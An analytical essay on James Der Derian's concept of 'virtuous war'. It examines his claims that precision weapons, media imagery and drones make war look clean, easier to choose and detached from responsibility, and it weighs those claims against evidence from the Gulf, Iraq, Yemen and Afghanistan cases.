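# James Der Derian's critique of "clean" and automated war, from precision weapons to drones

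## What Der Derian means by virtuous war

Virtuous war is James Der Derian's term for wars in which a state strikes from far away, loses few or none of its own people, and claims a moral purpose. Der Derian, a scholar of international relations, introduced the term around 2000 to describe how the United States and its allies had fought since the Gulf War of 1991. He worries that such wars look clean to the side that wages them, and that this appearance hides the killing and weakens the sense that anyone has to answer for it.

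Der Derian took his first degree at McGill University and then went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, according to the University of Sydney's profile *James Der Derian*. At Oxford he studied under Hedley Bull, a leading figure of the "English School", which sees states as rivals for power but also as members of a society with common rules. He later ran a project on information technology, war and peace at Brown University. He moved to Sydney in 2013 and was still directing the Centre for International Security Studies there in March 2026, according to Yuting Alina He's *2026 Michael Hintze Lecture*. He has also made five documentary films.

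### The definition

In *Virtuous war/virtual theory*, Der Derian (2000) describes the heart of virtuous war as a "technical capability and ethical imperative" to threaten violence from a distance and, if threats fail, to use it, "with no or minimal casualties". He does not specify here whose casualties he means, but his examples show that only the attacker's are low. He counts American and NATO dead, then remarks that most people could not give a figure for the other side.

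The technical half of the definition covers the sensors, networks and guided weapons that let commanders watch and strike distant places in near real time. The ethical half is the conviction that democracies should spread democracy and stop atrocities, by force if necessary. A year later, Der Derian's book *Virtuous War* (2001) widened the ethical half to "ethical and economic imperatives", adding free markets to democratic reform as a cause worth fighting for.

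Der Derian argues that technology alone does not make a revolution. In the First World War, the telephone already allowed generals to send hundreds of thousands of men to their deaths from a chateau well behind the lines. Strategists later promised that the radio, the tank, the aeroplane and finally the thermonuclear bomb would transform ordinary war or end it. Der Derian grants that newer technology changes and spreads much faster because it depends more on software than on hardware and more on networks than on single actors. But when he asks whether virtualization (the growing use of simulations, screens, sensors and networks to prepare, fight and show war) is a revolution, he answers, "On its own, no." It could become one when governments use it for a moral cause.

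He says much less about the moral cause on its own. He seems to imply that a government with good intentions but no easy way to act on them will usually not intervene. He jokes that the map of humanitarian intervention ended at Bosnia, with darkness over Rwanda.

This two-part structure bears on critics' charge that Der Derian is a technological determinist, someone who thinks that machines drive history and people follow. Lynch (2009), in *Book Review of ‘Virtuous War’*, warns that readers may take him for one. The ethical half is his best defense, since people have to supply it, but it does not fully answer the charge. In E-International Relations' interview *James Der Derian* (2016), he explained his interest in change as mostly a matter of "technology as the driver".

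The ethical half of the idea has a harder problem, and *Damage, Unincorporated, Part Two* (2011), a review essay on the academic blog The Disorder of Things, comes close to it. Der Derian describes the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke as a man who "practiced power politics while preaching moral responsibility", but he never works out how officials like Holbrooke think about the language of virtue or what they use it for. If they mean it, the moral purpose helps to cause the wars. If it is a cover for what they would have done anyway, virtuous war is only remote war with good publicity. Der Derian's argument needs moral purpose to be at least part of the cause, but he mostly leaves the question open.

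Der Derian wants the reader to hear "virtual" in "virtuous". He traces both words to a medieval notion of a power inherent in the supernatural, the natural virtue of a divine being. Both also once had a moral sense that went back to Greek and Roman ideas of right conduct. "Virtual" later became a neutral, technical word, while "virtuous" kept its moral sense but lost the older meaning of a quality that exerts influence just by being present. Der Derian thinks that attempts "to effect ethical change through technological and martial means" are now joining the two again. Etymology can't show that war has changed, but it does explain why he didn't settle for "humanitarian" or "high-tech", because he wanted a single word for both the claim to be good and the power to act at a distance.

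Der Derian may not hold firmly to any of this as a definition. In the 2001 book he calls virtuous war "indefinable, oxymoronic, and paradoxical", and Thomas Messer, in the E-International Relations review *Virtuous War*, quotes him as saying in 2012 that definitions "close down rather than open up" debate. Without a firm definition, it is hard to say which wars count. In the 2000 essay he gives three prototypes: the Gulf War, the Mogadishu raid of 1993 and the Kosovo air campaign of 1999. Kosovo fits very well, but Mogadishu, a street battle in which 18 Americans died, is hard to describe as violence from a distance.

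### From the Mojave Desert to Hollywood

Der Derian developed the idea of virtuous war from what he observed firsthand, beginning in 1994 with Desert Hammer VI, an army exercise at Fort Irwin, the National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert. A brigade from Fort Knox, Kentucky, had come to try out what Pentagon planners called the revolution in military affairs (RMA), the doctrine that sensors, computing and precision weapons (bombs and missiles that steer to an aim point) would transform how armies win. In the 2009 edition of *Virtuous War*, Der Derian describes the model infantryman of the coming century, who had night-vision scopes on his rifle, a satellite positioning set, a video camera, a one-inch screen on an arm in front of his eye and an already outdated computer in his backpack. The press release promised more "lethality, operations tempo and survivability".

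Every weapon in the exercise had a laser matched to its real range, which was 3,000 metres for the main battle tank. Sensors on vests and vehicles recorded hits and near misses and sent the data by microwave to the building where officers ran the battle. The resident force, which plays a Soviet-style enemy from the fictional country of Krasnovia, broke straight through the digitized American force. This is limited evidence against digitization, because the resident force knew the ground and rarely lost to anyone.

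Network-centric warfare is the part of this programme that was meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons so that information would pass quickly from detection to attack. Its best-known advocate was the American admiral Arthur Cebrowski. The label came into use only in the later 1990s, but the M1A2 tank in the Mojave already used this approach. Its information system could take in data from a radar aircraft, from small uncrewed aircraft with video cameras and from positioning satellites, and display friends and foes as icons on a computer map. A crew could therefore know about a vehicle none of them had seen, though the visitors on the hilltop still heard reports of "friendly fire" on the radio.

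Der Derian's third term is the military-industrial-media-entertainment network, or MIME-NET. It adds the media and entertainment businesses to the "military-industrial complex" that President Dwight Eisenhower warned Americans about in his 1961 farewell address. The acronym fits because Der Derian wants to study imitation, "the mimetic power that travels along the hyphens". Marines train in teams of four on the video game *Doom*, and simulations made for fighter pilots turn up in the special effects of *Independence Day*. His best example is the Institute for Creative Technologies in Los Angeles, which the army and the University of Southern California opened in 1999 with over $40 million so that military war-gamers and studio artists could build simulations together. At the opening ceremony, the Secretary of the Army shared a stage with the head of the computer firm Silicon Graphics and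 the president of the Motion Picture Association of America.

Der Derian admits that this borrowing between the military, industry and entertainment is old. Henry Ford copied the Royal Navy's methods for mass-producing cannon and ships, and the Hollywood studios then copied Ford. But he thinks the network has a new ability "seamlessly to merge the production, representation and execution of war".

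The word "seamlessly" is doubtful. The institute in Los Angeles is good evidence of a partnership between an army, a university and the film and computer industries, but it isn't evidence about newspapers and broadcasters. Messer, in a review for E-International Relations, complains that Der Derian treats the media as a single thing. Lynch, another reviewer, makes the same point by noting that credulous reporting helped to bring about the Iraq war, but journalists also helped to discredit the claims used to justify it.

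### What he could see from the hilltop

Der Derian spent seven years on these visits. He went to simulation trade conferences in Orlando, to Central Command in Tampa, where programmers were turning the lessons of the Gulf War into games for the next one, and to Hohenfels in Germany, where an American division rehearsed its deployment to Bosnia. In 1999 he watched the navy and marines stage a mock occupation of the San Francisco Bay area in an exercise named Urban Warrior, with both fake and real protesters present. He visited Vicenza in Italy to compare the claims for the Kosovo air campaign with its results. He interviewed Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official whom he calls the "Yoda" of the RMA. He also interviewed General Wesley Clark, who had commanded NATO's forces in the Kosovo campaign, the day before Clark left the army.

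Der Derian's stated aim was to get around the Pentagon's public affairs operation and see how doctrine worked in practice. He did not really manage this at Fort Irwin. A major drove the press party to a hilltop and explained the battle as it unfolded. Der Derian learned only afterwards, from a defence-industry representative in a back room, that the fight had begun out of sight with the launch of a cruise missile off the Californian coast. He writes that at the end of the first day he had no better sense of whether the army's claims were true, partly because the digitization was barely visible. He had to rely on the brochures and the briefers.

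Der Derian's visits are good evidence of how the American military talked about its new way of war, what it rehearsed, and which companies helped, but they can't establish that digitized units fight better or that officers who train on screens order more strikes. As he says himself, nobody died in the exercises he watched, and the difference between life and death was "nowhere in sight".

One of the book's most vivid observations is of Der Derian himself. When the Krasnovian tanks came over the ridge, he raised his camera, noticed that everyone else had run, and froze. He felt that he was "there, but not there", able to imagine death and deny it in the same moment. Elsewhere in the book he attributes the same double state to soldiers in war. He may well be right about them, but his evidence from that hill is his own reaction as a professor with a camera.

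Der Derian would accept part of this. He describes his approach as "thin on explanation and thick on description" and says it is concerned more with consequences than causes. The Disorder of Things also objects that the people subjected to high-tech war are almost missing from his account, as they are from the other two books under review. That objection is harder to dismiss, and the omission is awkward because his main charge against virtuous war is that it hides the dead.

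Der Derian took from Paul Virilio, the French theorist of speed, the idea that faster weapons and communications change war itself by shrinking the distance and time in which it happens. He took from Jean Baudrillard, the French philosopher of simulation, the idea that a copy can come to count as reality, so that exercise, broadcast and battle grow hard to tell apart. But he still considers war real, and writes that virtuous war is in the end "still about killing".

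### The two editions and the argument they make

Westview Press published the first edition of *Virtuous War* on 7 June 2001, three months before the September 11 attacks. Publishers Weekly's review admired the book but found its theory too dense for general readers. Der Derian seems to have come to a similar view. He cut a chapter on virtual theory from the second edition (Routledge, 2009) as "too much for readers preferring a travelogue", as quoted by E-International Relations.

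Lynch counts four new chapters in the second edition of *Virtuous War* (2009), along with a revised introduction. The new chapters are almost certainly the last four of the book's twelve: "A virtual theory of the global event", "After 9/11", "Global media in an Age of Infoterror" and "The desert of the real and the simulacra of war". Chapters 1 to 8 run from the Mojave to Kosovo, and their stops match those advertised on the jacket of the first edition (2001). That edition came out in June 2001, so it could not have contained "After 9/11" or, very probably, the two chapters that follow it. "A virtual theory of the global event" is less certain to be new, because its subject overlaps with that of the chapter Der Derian cut. But he presents the additions as an attempt to salvage something from virtual theory, which fits this chapter. On Routledge's page for the second edition, the chapter's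 title ends in "Global Accident" instead of "global event".

The additions turned a forecast into an explanation of past events. In a September 2009 lecture in New York, also called *Virtuous War*, Der Derian said virtuous war was "auditioned in the Balkans, and dress-rehearsed in Afghanistan" before it took centre stage in Iraq.

Der Derian's travel writing contains four linked claims. The first is that cameras and precision weapons make war look clean to the people who wage or watch it. The second is that governments find it easier to choose a war that looks clean and in which they lose few of their own people. The third is that people who kill from afar through a screen can learn how to do it without learning "to take responsibility for it". The fourth is that the systems used to prepare and run such wars increasingly steer decisions they should only inform, which risks what he calls a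 "networked accident". These systems are mainly simulations, media and networks; weapons that pick their own targets play little part in his account. He tends to present all this as one development, but each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true while the next is false. For example, television can hide the dead without making governments more willing to bomb.

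## How precision weapons make war look clean and easier to choose

Der Derian argues that precision weapons make war look clean, and that this makes war easier to choose. Cameras and briefings show bombs hitting their targets, and the government counts its own dead but not the enemy's. The public therefore sees a war that does little harm, and leaders find the next one easier to start. Der Derian has good evidence for the early steps in this argument but much less for the last one.

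### From the bomb camera to the body count

During the 1991 Gulf War, television audiences watched footage from cameras in the noses of guided bombs. The cameras stopped working on impact, so the footage could show that a bomb hit a building but not who was inside. Lynch writes that this footage merged television news with the video game and hid thousands of deaths.

At the time, Cokie Roberts of ABC told General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, that a building in a bombsight looked like a video game, and asked whether viewers were losing any sense of the horrors of war. Schwarzkopf replied that people were dying and that "at this stage of the game" nobody should be frivolous. In *War as Game*, Der Derian (2003) takes the phrase as a sign that neither the military nor the public could keep war and games apart. It is weak evidence for that claim, because the phrase is a common idiom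 and the rest of Schwarzkopf's answer was about the dead.

The footage also gave viewers a poor idea of how often the bombs hit, because it showed one hit after another. According to *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the General Accounting Office's audit for Congress, the F-117 stealth aircraft hit with between 41 and 60 percent of its bombs. The Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor had all reported 80 percent. The auditors also listed reported hits that the video did not support, though they still considered the actual rate highly effective.

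By 2003 the networks were doing some of this work themselves. They built studio sets that looked like military command centres (Fox called its own the "War Room"), hired retired generals as commentators, and showed computer graphics of Iraq from companies that also supplied the armed forces. But the Pentagon let reporters travel with its units, which Der Derian calls "a courageous decision" because nobody knew what they would film. Pictures of American prisoners and news of unexpected casualties reached the public, so the government's control over what people saw was far from complete.

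The counting of the dead is better evidence for his case. These are the figures he gives in *War as Game*:

| War | Dead on the American or allied side | Dead on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 270 Americans, over half by accident or friendly fire | no solid number |
| Mogadishu raid, 1993 | 18 Americans | no solid number |
| Kosovo, 1999 | none | no solid number |
| Afghanistan, to January 2002 | 20 Americans, one of them by hostile fire | over 3,000 civilians, by one disputed estimate |
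| Iraq, to the fall of Baghdad, 2003 | 138 Americans and Britons | 2,000–10,000 soldiers and 1,000–3,000 civilians |

The zero for Kosovo needs a qualification, "barring accidents", that Der Derian had included three years earlier. The right-hand column is mostly empty because the American military chose not to collect the figures. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, said, "we don't do body counts". Two weeks into the Iraq war, his command's chief spokesman could say that exactly 73 American and British troops had died, but he called the number of Iraqi dead "not knowable" and possibly meaningless.

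Der Derian took his figures for Iraqi deaths from what he calls an extensive Google search, and the ranges are so wide that they mainly show how little anyone knew. They were also too low. Iraq Body Count, which compiles deaths from press and official reports, later recorded roughly 7,000 civilian deaths up to the start of May 2003, more than twice his upper figure, though over a slightly longer period. His low figures make the invasion look cleaner than it was, so correcting them strengthens his argument.

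The reluctance to count casualties went beyond the military. In *9/11 and Its Consequences for the Discipline* (2004), Der Derian recalls a conference in North Carolina a few days after the invasion began. A communications professor on his panel more or less dropped her own talk to attack anyone who thought the press should cover enemy or civilian casualties during wartime. This is one panelist's anecdote, but it suggests that some civilians left out the enemy dead without any order from the Pentagon.

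In *War and peace*, Gregory (2012) describes a similar effect in how people talk about war. High-tech war appears "surgical, sensitive and scrupulous", while the wars of militias and guerrillas, who use cheap weapons and kill civilians, seem like a throwback. The contrast makes it easier to forget that guided bombs kill civilians too.

### Two numbers that need care

Der Derian also claims that the ratio of soldiers to civilians among the casualties of war has reversed over a century and is now 1 to 8. He repeats the claim in *Information Flows in War and Peace*, this time explicitly about deaths, and gives no source in either place. His own figures for Iraq don't fit it. His highest number for civilians and lowest for soldiers are 3,000 and 2,000, or one and a half civilians for every soldier. His lowest number for civilians and highest for soldiers give ten dead soldiers for every dead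 civilian.

The ratio is doubtful for war in general too. A ratio of 1 to 8 means about 89 percent of the dead are civilians. In 2010 Adam Roberts, one of the Oxford professors whose teaching Der Derian credits, argued in the journal *Survival* that the popular claim of 80 to 90 percent has no sound statistical basis. Even if the ratio were correct, it would be weak evidence against precision weapons, because a worldwide ratio includes civil wars fought with rifles and machetes.

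Another of his examples is the Patriot, the American missile that was supposed to shoot down Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991. During the war, officials credited it with destroying 100 percent of the Scuds. The figure fell to 96 percent in testimony to Congress after the war, then to 25 percent after an Army review, and to less than 9 percent after an independent one. Der Derian also writes that the first President Bush declared, at the factory that made the missile, that America had "kicked" the Vietnam syndrome, the public's supposed refusal to support wars in which many American soldiers die. Bush actually made the remark in Washington, two weeks after he visited the factory during the war in February 1991.

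Congressional auditors reported in 1992 that they had found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of Patriot engagements, and that the data could not settle the rest. This lowest Patriot figure is therefore closer to the share of proven successes than to the share of all successes. The Patriot is also a defensive weapon, so we can't infer from its failures how many Iraqis died under American bombs. But as with the F-117, the impressive number came out while people were watching, and the corrections came later.

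### Fewer deaths per strike, or fewer deaths

Der Derian writes that guided weapons made up less than 10 percent of the weapons used in the first Iraq war and just under 70 percent in the second. Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) supports the second figure, giving 68 percent of 29,199 munitions. It also notes that the Air Force's report did not assess whether any of the bombs were accurate.

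Der Derian infers that "with increased precision comes an increase in lethality", but his examples are two friendly-fire accidents in Afghanistan, which can't support a general rule. The total numbers of weapons used suggest the opposite. According to *Warplanes* (2003), a tally by the military news site StrategyPage, American and allied aircraft used about as many guided weapons in 1991 (17,000) as in 2003 (18,467). The guided share rose mainly because the number of unguided bombs fell from 210,000 to 9,251.

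The best reply to Der Derian starts with the accuracy of guided weapons. An air force with unguided bombs has to drop many of them, most of which miss, to be fairly sure of hitting one building. A guided bomb can do the same job with a smaller explosion and fewer misses. The U.S. Air Force's *Shock air forces hit Iraq* reports that the opening strikes of the 2003 air campaign used only guided weapons, to limit harm to civilians. That is the Air Force's account of its own motives, but the physics supports it. Messer makes a similar point against *Virtuous War*, noting that governments also use technology to reduce civilian casualties.

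That reply has limits, because guidance takes a bomb to the place someone chose, and the choice can be wrong. In February 1991 two laser-guided bombs hit the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad as planned and killed several hundred civilians inside. American planners had thought it was a command post. Guided weapons also played a smaller part in the 1991 war than their reputation suggests. Their makers' ideal was one bomb per target, but GAO found that aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs on each target they destroyed. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in the Air Force Association's *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, attacked the audit's earlier public summary and found it "difficult to imagine worse military advice", but the association exists to promote air power.

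The war of 2003 used cluster weapons as well as carefully aimed single bombs. Human Rights Watch, using the air commander's count of munitions, lists 1,276 cluster weapons containing nearly 248,000 bomblets in total. Each weapon scatters its bomblets over a wide area, so steering it accurately does not make it precise for people living nearby.

Even if guided weapons kill fewer civilians per strike, total civilian deaths can rise if there are more strikes. In an invented example, an air force without guided weapons carries out 100 strikes and kills 2 civilians in each, for a total of 200 deaths. With guided weapons, it kills an average of 0.5 civilians per strike, but it carries out 500 strikes because each one now seems acceptable, for a total of 250 deaths. Total deaths fall only if the number of strikes grows by a smaller factor than deaths per strike shrink, which in this example means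 fewer than 400 strikes.

Both sides can be right. A military lawyer who compares two ways of hitting the same building should usually prefer the guided bomb. But that comparison can't address Der Derian's worry, which is about the buildings that nobody would have bombed without guided bombs.

The two Iraq wars show no sign of such an increase. Between 1991 and 2003, the number of bombs fell from 227,000 to 28,000 and combat flights from 70,000 to 20,752. But the comparison is rough, because the coalition bombed for more than five weeks before its main ground attack in 1991, while in 2003 the ground invasion began alongside the bombing. It also leaves out the possibility that worries Der Derian most, that without guided weapons there might have been no second war.

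### Does clean war lower the threshold?

In the first edition of *Virtuous War*, Der Derian argues that when order and predictability decline, "leaders reach for the technological fix". In *War as Game* he adds that they do so because they fear the Vietnam syndrome, and precision weapons offer the prospect of avoiding the body bags that set it off.

Precision weapons plausibly make war easier to choose. Der Derian notes that pictures of a starving child helped draw American troops into Somalia, and that pictures of a dead American soldier dragged through the streets hastened their departure. If a few televised deaths can end an intervention, a way of fighting that avoids such deaths removes one reason not to start it. Even the auditors at GAO judged war partly by its casualties, calling the Gulf War perhaps the most successful American war of the century "by some measures", chiefly its low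 American casualties and short duration.

But the Gulf War is a poor example of precision weapons making war easier to choose. Der Derian says that the United States sent 550,000 troops and bombed for six weeks because it feared another Vietnam. Its leaders prepared for heavy losses and went to war anyway. Losses looked low only afterwards, so they can't explain the decision to fight, though they may have encouraged later decisions to go to war.

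Der Derian's claim that precision weapons make war easier to choose is hard to test because guided weapons came into wide use just as the Soviet Union collapsed. The collapse alone would have freed the United States to intervene more often, so interventions could have risen after 1991 even if the weapons hardly mattered.

Records of particular decisions would help more. They might show that leaders rejected an attack when they expected many casualties, then approved it when guided weapons lowered the estimate, though the threat had not changed. Target lists could show whether planners began to approve sites in crowded cities that they had previously ruled out. Researchers could also compare governments that faced similar crises with and without these weapons, or run survey experiments that vary the expected deaths on each side and measure support for an attack, though surveys would test only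 the public's reaction and not leaders' decisions. Der Derian offers none of this evidence. If leaders turned out to approve the same attacks whatever casualties their advisers forecast, he would be wrong that precision weapons make war easier to choose, even if he were right about everything the public sees.

### September 11 and Iraq

In the last three chapters of his book's 2009 edition, Der Derian applies his argument to September 11 and the wars that followed. According to the publisher's summary, a "misguided faith in virtuous war" led to a flawed response to September 11 and then to a disastrous war in Iraq. The summary describes an America "blinded by virtue, emboldened by technological superiority, seized by a mimetic terror". Mimetic terror here means that enemies who fear and hate each other begin to imitate each other.

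Der Derian had worked out much of this in earlier essays. *9.11*, which he wrote for the Social Science Research Council in the autumn of 2001, describes television coverage of the first air strikes on Afghanistan. One side of the screen showed President Bush and his officials in high resolution, while the other showed Kabul at night in grainy green, with "nobody in sight". Bush told the world that there was no neutral ground, and Osama bin Laden, in a taped statement, divided it into the faithful and the infidels. Der Derian argues that each man's picture of the war needed the other's, though he denies that the two were morally equivalent.

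The essay also stretches the concept of virtuous war to include holy-war rhetoric on both sides, surveillance in American airports and homes, and a "dirty war" of bombing and special operations. A term that broad is hard to refute. But Der Derian's instincts about the war itself were good, given that the Americans stayed in Afghanistan for twenty years. He ends with a Russian taxi driver in Chicago who told him, on the night the bombing of Iraq began in 1991, that the Russians had been promised ten weeks in Afghanistan and had spent ten years there.

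*Information Flows in War and Peace* seems to cover the same ground as the book's chapter on "InfoTerror". Der Derian argues there that images sent around the world in real time spread fear, hatred and empathy faster than anyone can deliberate. He thinks this helped the age of terror displace the information age so quickly. His argument reasonably explains why the public accepted a hurried response to September 11, but not why the response included Iraq.

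In his 2004 essay, Der Derian goes section by section through the National Security Strategy that the White House published in 2002. In it, the White House claims a right to act against emerging threats "even if uncertainty remains" about the time and place of an attack, which he calls a blank check. It also promises that America's reasons will be clear, its force measured and its cause just. "In short, war will be virtuous", he comments. Precision weapons matter to the promise of measured force, because a government can only make that promise if it believes its weapons can deliver such force.

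This is his best evidence that the two halves of virtuous war were combined in official policy. But a published strategy shows how a government wanted to justify its wars, and may not show why it fought them. In the same document, the Bush administration calls weapons of mass destruction in hostile hands the gravest danger to freedom. Someone who thinks it invaded Iraq out of fear of such weapons, made worse by September 11 and bad intelligence, can quote the document just as well.

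One alternative explanation is that neoconservatives in the administration wanted to remove Saddam Hussein and remake the region. This overlaps with Der Derian's account, since he treats their zeal for democracy as part of the virtue, but it attributes the war to a particular group of people rather than to a way of war. Another is oil, which he dismisses in *War as Game* as a "conspiracy theory". A third is that the United States, with no rival left, wanted to show its strength. None of these explanations depends on precision weapons as a motive, but all are compatible with leaders having expected the war to be easy.

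Der Derian finds the same "virtuous imperatives" in President Clinton's strategy and suggests that Clinton and other liberal interventionists "prepared the high ground" for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Clinton had the moral language and many of the weapons, and he did not invade. He bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998. If faith in virtuous war was already present under Clinton, something else has to explain why the invasion came in 2003, most obviously September 11. Der Derian could answer that the attacks supplied the mimetic terror. That may be true, but then faith in clean war was at most one condition among several.

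The belief that the Iraq war would bring few casualties was probably a condition for choosing it, because it helps explain why the war looked acceptable. The administration tried to persuade Americans that the war would be short and its costs limited, according to Logos' *Surge Protectors?*, a review of two books on Iraq. Der Derian notes that the invasion plan called for three fewer divisions than traditionalists in the Pentagon had wanted. Nearly 4,500 American troops had died in Iraq by the time the army left in 2011, so the war that he puts at "center stage" did not stay virtuous by his own definition. This only partly weakens his argument, because his claim is about what leaders believed when they chose the war. But the argument also depends on leaders rejecting the war if they had expected those losses, and he doesn't show that they would have.

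The reviewers mostly raise other objections. Lynch thinks events bore out the first edition, but he also cites the media scholar Philip Hammond's complaint that postmodern theorists mistake the Left's weakness at one moment for the impossibility of political action. If people chose these wars, other people could have opposed them, and Lynch finds little in the book about how. Messer regrets that the new chapters add no sustained theory and suspects the book had begun to seem dated, since precision weapons had gone from novelty to routine.

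The review in The Disorder of Things raises the more serious objection, that Der Derian barely mentions the American army's turn from technological solutions to counterinsurgency. By 2009 the army had made this change in Iraq and Afghanistan, where academics were advising troops on local culture. Der Derian knew about it because he was co-directing a documentary on the subject, *Human Terrain*. If faith in clean, distant war had driven American policy since September 11, he needed to explain why the army abandoned so much of it once the war went badly.

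## How drones separate killing from its consequences

Der Derian first applied his claim about responsibility to simulators. He wrote in 2000 that soldiers who practise for war on advanced simulators learn how to kill but not "to take responsibility for it". In the same essay, he extended this to "virtual executions of war", meaning real attacks that soldiers carry out through screens. He repeated the claim in his 2009 New York lecture, where he called the power to keep death out of sight the "most morally dubious danger" of virtuous war.

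Der Derian understates the difference between simulators and real attacks. A trainee in a simulator has no deaths to take responsibility for, while a drone operator helps to kill people and often watches them die. Der Derian quotes Michael Herr, who learned while reporting on the Vietnam War that he was as responsible for what he saw as for what he did. By Herr's standard, an operator who follows a man for weeks and then sees his body is responsible for more than a bomber pilot who sees only lights on the ground.

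### The Yemen strike

Der Derian's main example of remote killing is an American strike in Yemen on 3 November 2002. He wrote in 2003 that virtuous war "came of age" when a Predator drone with Hellfire missiles found an al-Qaeda target in the desert and someone ordered the kill "from six thousand miles away".

The target was Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, whom American officials suspected of organising the attack on the warship USS Cole in 2000. The strike killed him and five other men in a car in Marib province. One of the five, Kamal Derwish, was an American citizen.

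The CIA operated the drone, but the final order came from the military. According to Airwars' *‘OK, fine. Shoot him.’* (2012), Lieutenant General Michael DeLong, deputy head of Central Command, watched the live video in Tampa, Florida, while on the phone with CIA director George Tenet. Tenet asked whether DeLong would give the order, and DeLong said he would. President Bush had already let the CIA kill or capture al-Qaeda members without asking him each time. Yemen's president had agreed to armed Predators over his country, according to Airwars' *Yemen*, a timeline of American operations there. The Independent reported that the drone's operators were most probably at CIA headquarters in Virginia.

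The strike was public within two days. CNN's *Sources* (2002) carried an official's confirmation and an interview in which Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, praised "a very successful tactical operation" but did not mention Derwish. Officials later said the CIA had known an American was in the car but had not been aiming at him, according to a press report quoted in emptywheel's blog post *Revisiting the Al-Harithi/Derwish Assassination*. Amnesty International, quoted in Green Left's *YEMEN*, said the killings were extrajudicial executions if the Americans had deliberately killed suspects who posed no immediate threat instead of arresting them. After Wolfowitz's interview, senior officials did not openly acknowledge the covert drone programme again for many years.

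The strike fits the part of Der Derian's definition about distance and safety, but it fits the moral part less well because it was not an attempt to spread democracy or stop an atrocity. Wolfowitz spoke of getting "rid of somebody dangerous", disrupting the enemy's tactics and pressuring governments that supported such people. Der Derian also cites the strike as a sign that the human role in war is "shrinking in numbers and significance", but killing these six men required a president's standing permission and the involvement of a CIA director, a general and a crew.

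Der Derian treats three claims about killing by drone as one: that the operator feels less, that the public sees less, and that officials answer for less. Any of them could be true without the others, and the Yemen strike neither proves nor disproves any of them. Accounts of the strike don't describe what the crew felt, the public heard about it quickly, and DeLong later described his own part to an interviewer.

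### What the operator feels

The usual argument is that drone operators feel less about killing because they are far away from it. Dave Grossman, who studied how soldiers learn to kill, argued in the 1990s that distance and screens help people overcome their reluctance to kill. Critics of drones have since written of a "Playstation mentality". The geographer Derek Gregory, in *From a View to a Kill* (2011), thinks this description may be wrong. The video is detailed and continuous, and crews like to say that they are only eighteen inches from the battlefield, the distance from the eye to the screen. One pilot, who wrote that "death observed was still death", saw two boys ride a bicycle into the picture seconds before his missile hit.

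Gregory worries that this closeness is selective. Crews talk to their own soldiers by radio and hear the fear in their voices and the gunfire around them, but they see Afghans only as silent figures on a screen. When one Predator pilot said that he "knew people down there", he meant American soldiers and marines. Grossman himself thought that feeling accountable to comrades was a powerful way to overcome the reluctance to kill. A crew that feels responsible for the soldiers below may therefore see threats to them everywhere.

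Gregory's case is an airstrike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. Before dawn, twelve American special forces soldiers and about fifty Afghan police and soldiers had landed near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. A gunship spotted vehicles some way off, and a Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada followed them for more than three hours. The crew wanted to find weapons. The camera operator said one truck "would make a beautiful target". When an image analyst reported at least one child, the pilot complained that the analyst was quick to call out children but not rifles. When the travellers stopped to pray, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. The children were relabelled "potential adolescents", and the air controller with the ground team agreed that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

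When two helicopters finally attacked, the convoy was twelve miles from Khod and no longer heading there. The people in it were civilians, and U.S. Forces-Afghanistan (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The helicopter crews launched the missiles from near the convoy. The Predator did not fire, but its crew in Nevada told everyone else what they were looking at.

This fits Gregory's argument, but Der Derian could use it too. The crew joked and grew impatient during the wait, and afterwards consoled themselves that there was "No way to tell from here". They seem to have felt a great deal for the soldiers at Khod but very little for the people in the trucks. The claim that the operator feels less is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

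Gregory later complicated the story in *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, a longer study on his website, Geographical Imaginations. The video was poor and mostly showed only the lead pickup and part of the second vehicle. The pickup's passengers were all male, while the women and children were in the other two vehicles. The ground team had no laptop to receive the video, so it relied on what the crew told it. The team also had reasons to be afraid. An ambush had wounded five of the commander's men on an earlier mission, and intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were gathering. The air controller, who was on the last mission of his tour, called the vehicles "bad" before the Predator had them on camera.

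The first people to want the strike were soldiers in physical danger, and their fear did not come from a screen. This weakens Gregory's explanation as well as Der Derian's. But the controller admitted early on that the rules of engagement did not yet allow an attack, and the Predator crew's mistaken descriptions helped supply the missing justification.

The crew misread ordinary Afghan behaviour, a problem close to the subject of Der Derian's documentary *Human Terrain*. He drew on the film in a lecture on virtuous war at York University in Ontario. It follows academics who joined combat troops, so it isn't evidence about drone crews. If anything, it gives a reason to doubt that distance is the root of the problem, since the academics worked close to the fighting and their story still ends in tragedy.

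Williams, in *Distant Intimacy*, thinks the ethical problem lies less in the operator's feelings than in the one-sided relationship between operator and target. An operator may learn a great deal about a man's life before killing him, while the man knows nothing about the operator and can't correct a mistake about who he is or give himself up. "You cannot surrender to a Reaper", Williams writes, referring to the Predator's more heavily armed successor. He concedes that nobody can surrender to a bomber or a cruise missile either. But defenders of drones say they let commanders judge each target as an individual, and Williams finds it troubling that the individual has no part in the judgment.

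Ukrainian drone pilots have since accepted a surrender, which Rebera and Wood (2025) describe in *Virtues and Rules in War*. In 2023, the pilots used drones to hunt a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches until he raised his hands and pleaded. They suspected a trick but hesitated. After officers of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred, a drone guided him to Ukrainian positions. The pilot who first made contact said he "still felt sorry for him", even though Anitin was an enemy.

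This is good evidence against the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who doubts that a screen can convey enough of a person's humanity for real mercy. It is only one case, though, and these pilots were not fighting a virtuous war. Rebera and Wood note that Ukrainian pilots work close enough to the front to be in almost constant danger. Anitin could also walk to troops who would take him prisoner. A man under a Reaper in Pakistan usually had no American troops nearby to surrender to, because the drone was used so that they didn't have to be there.

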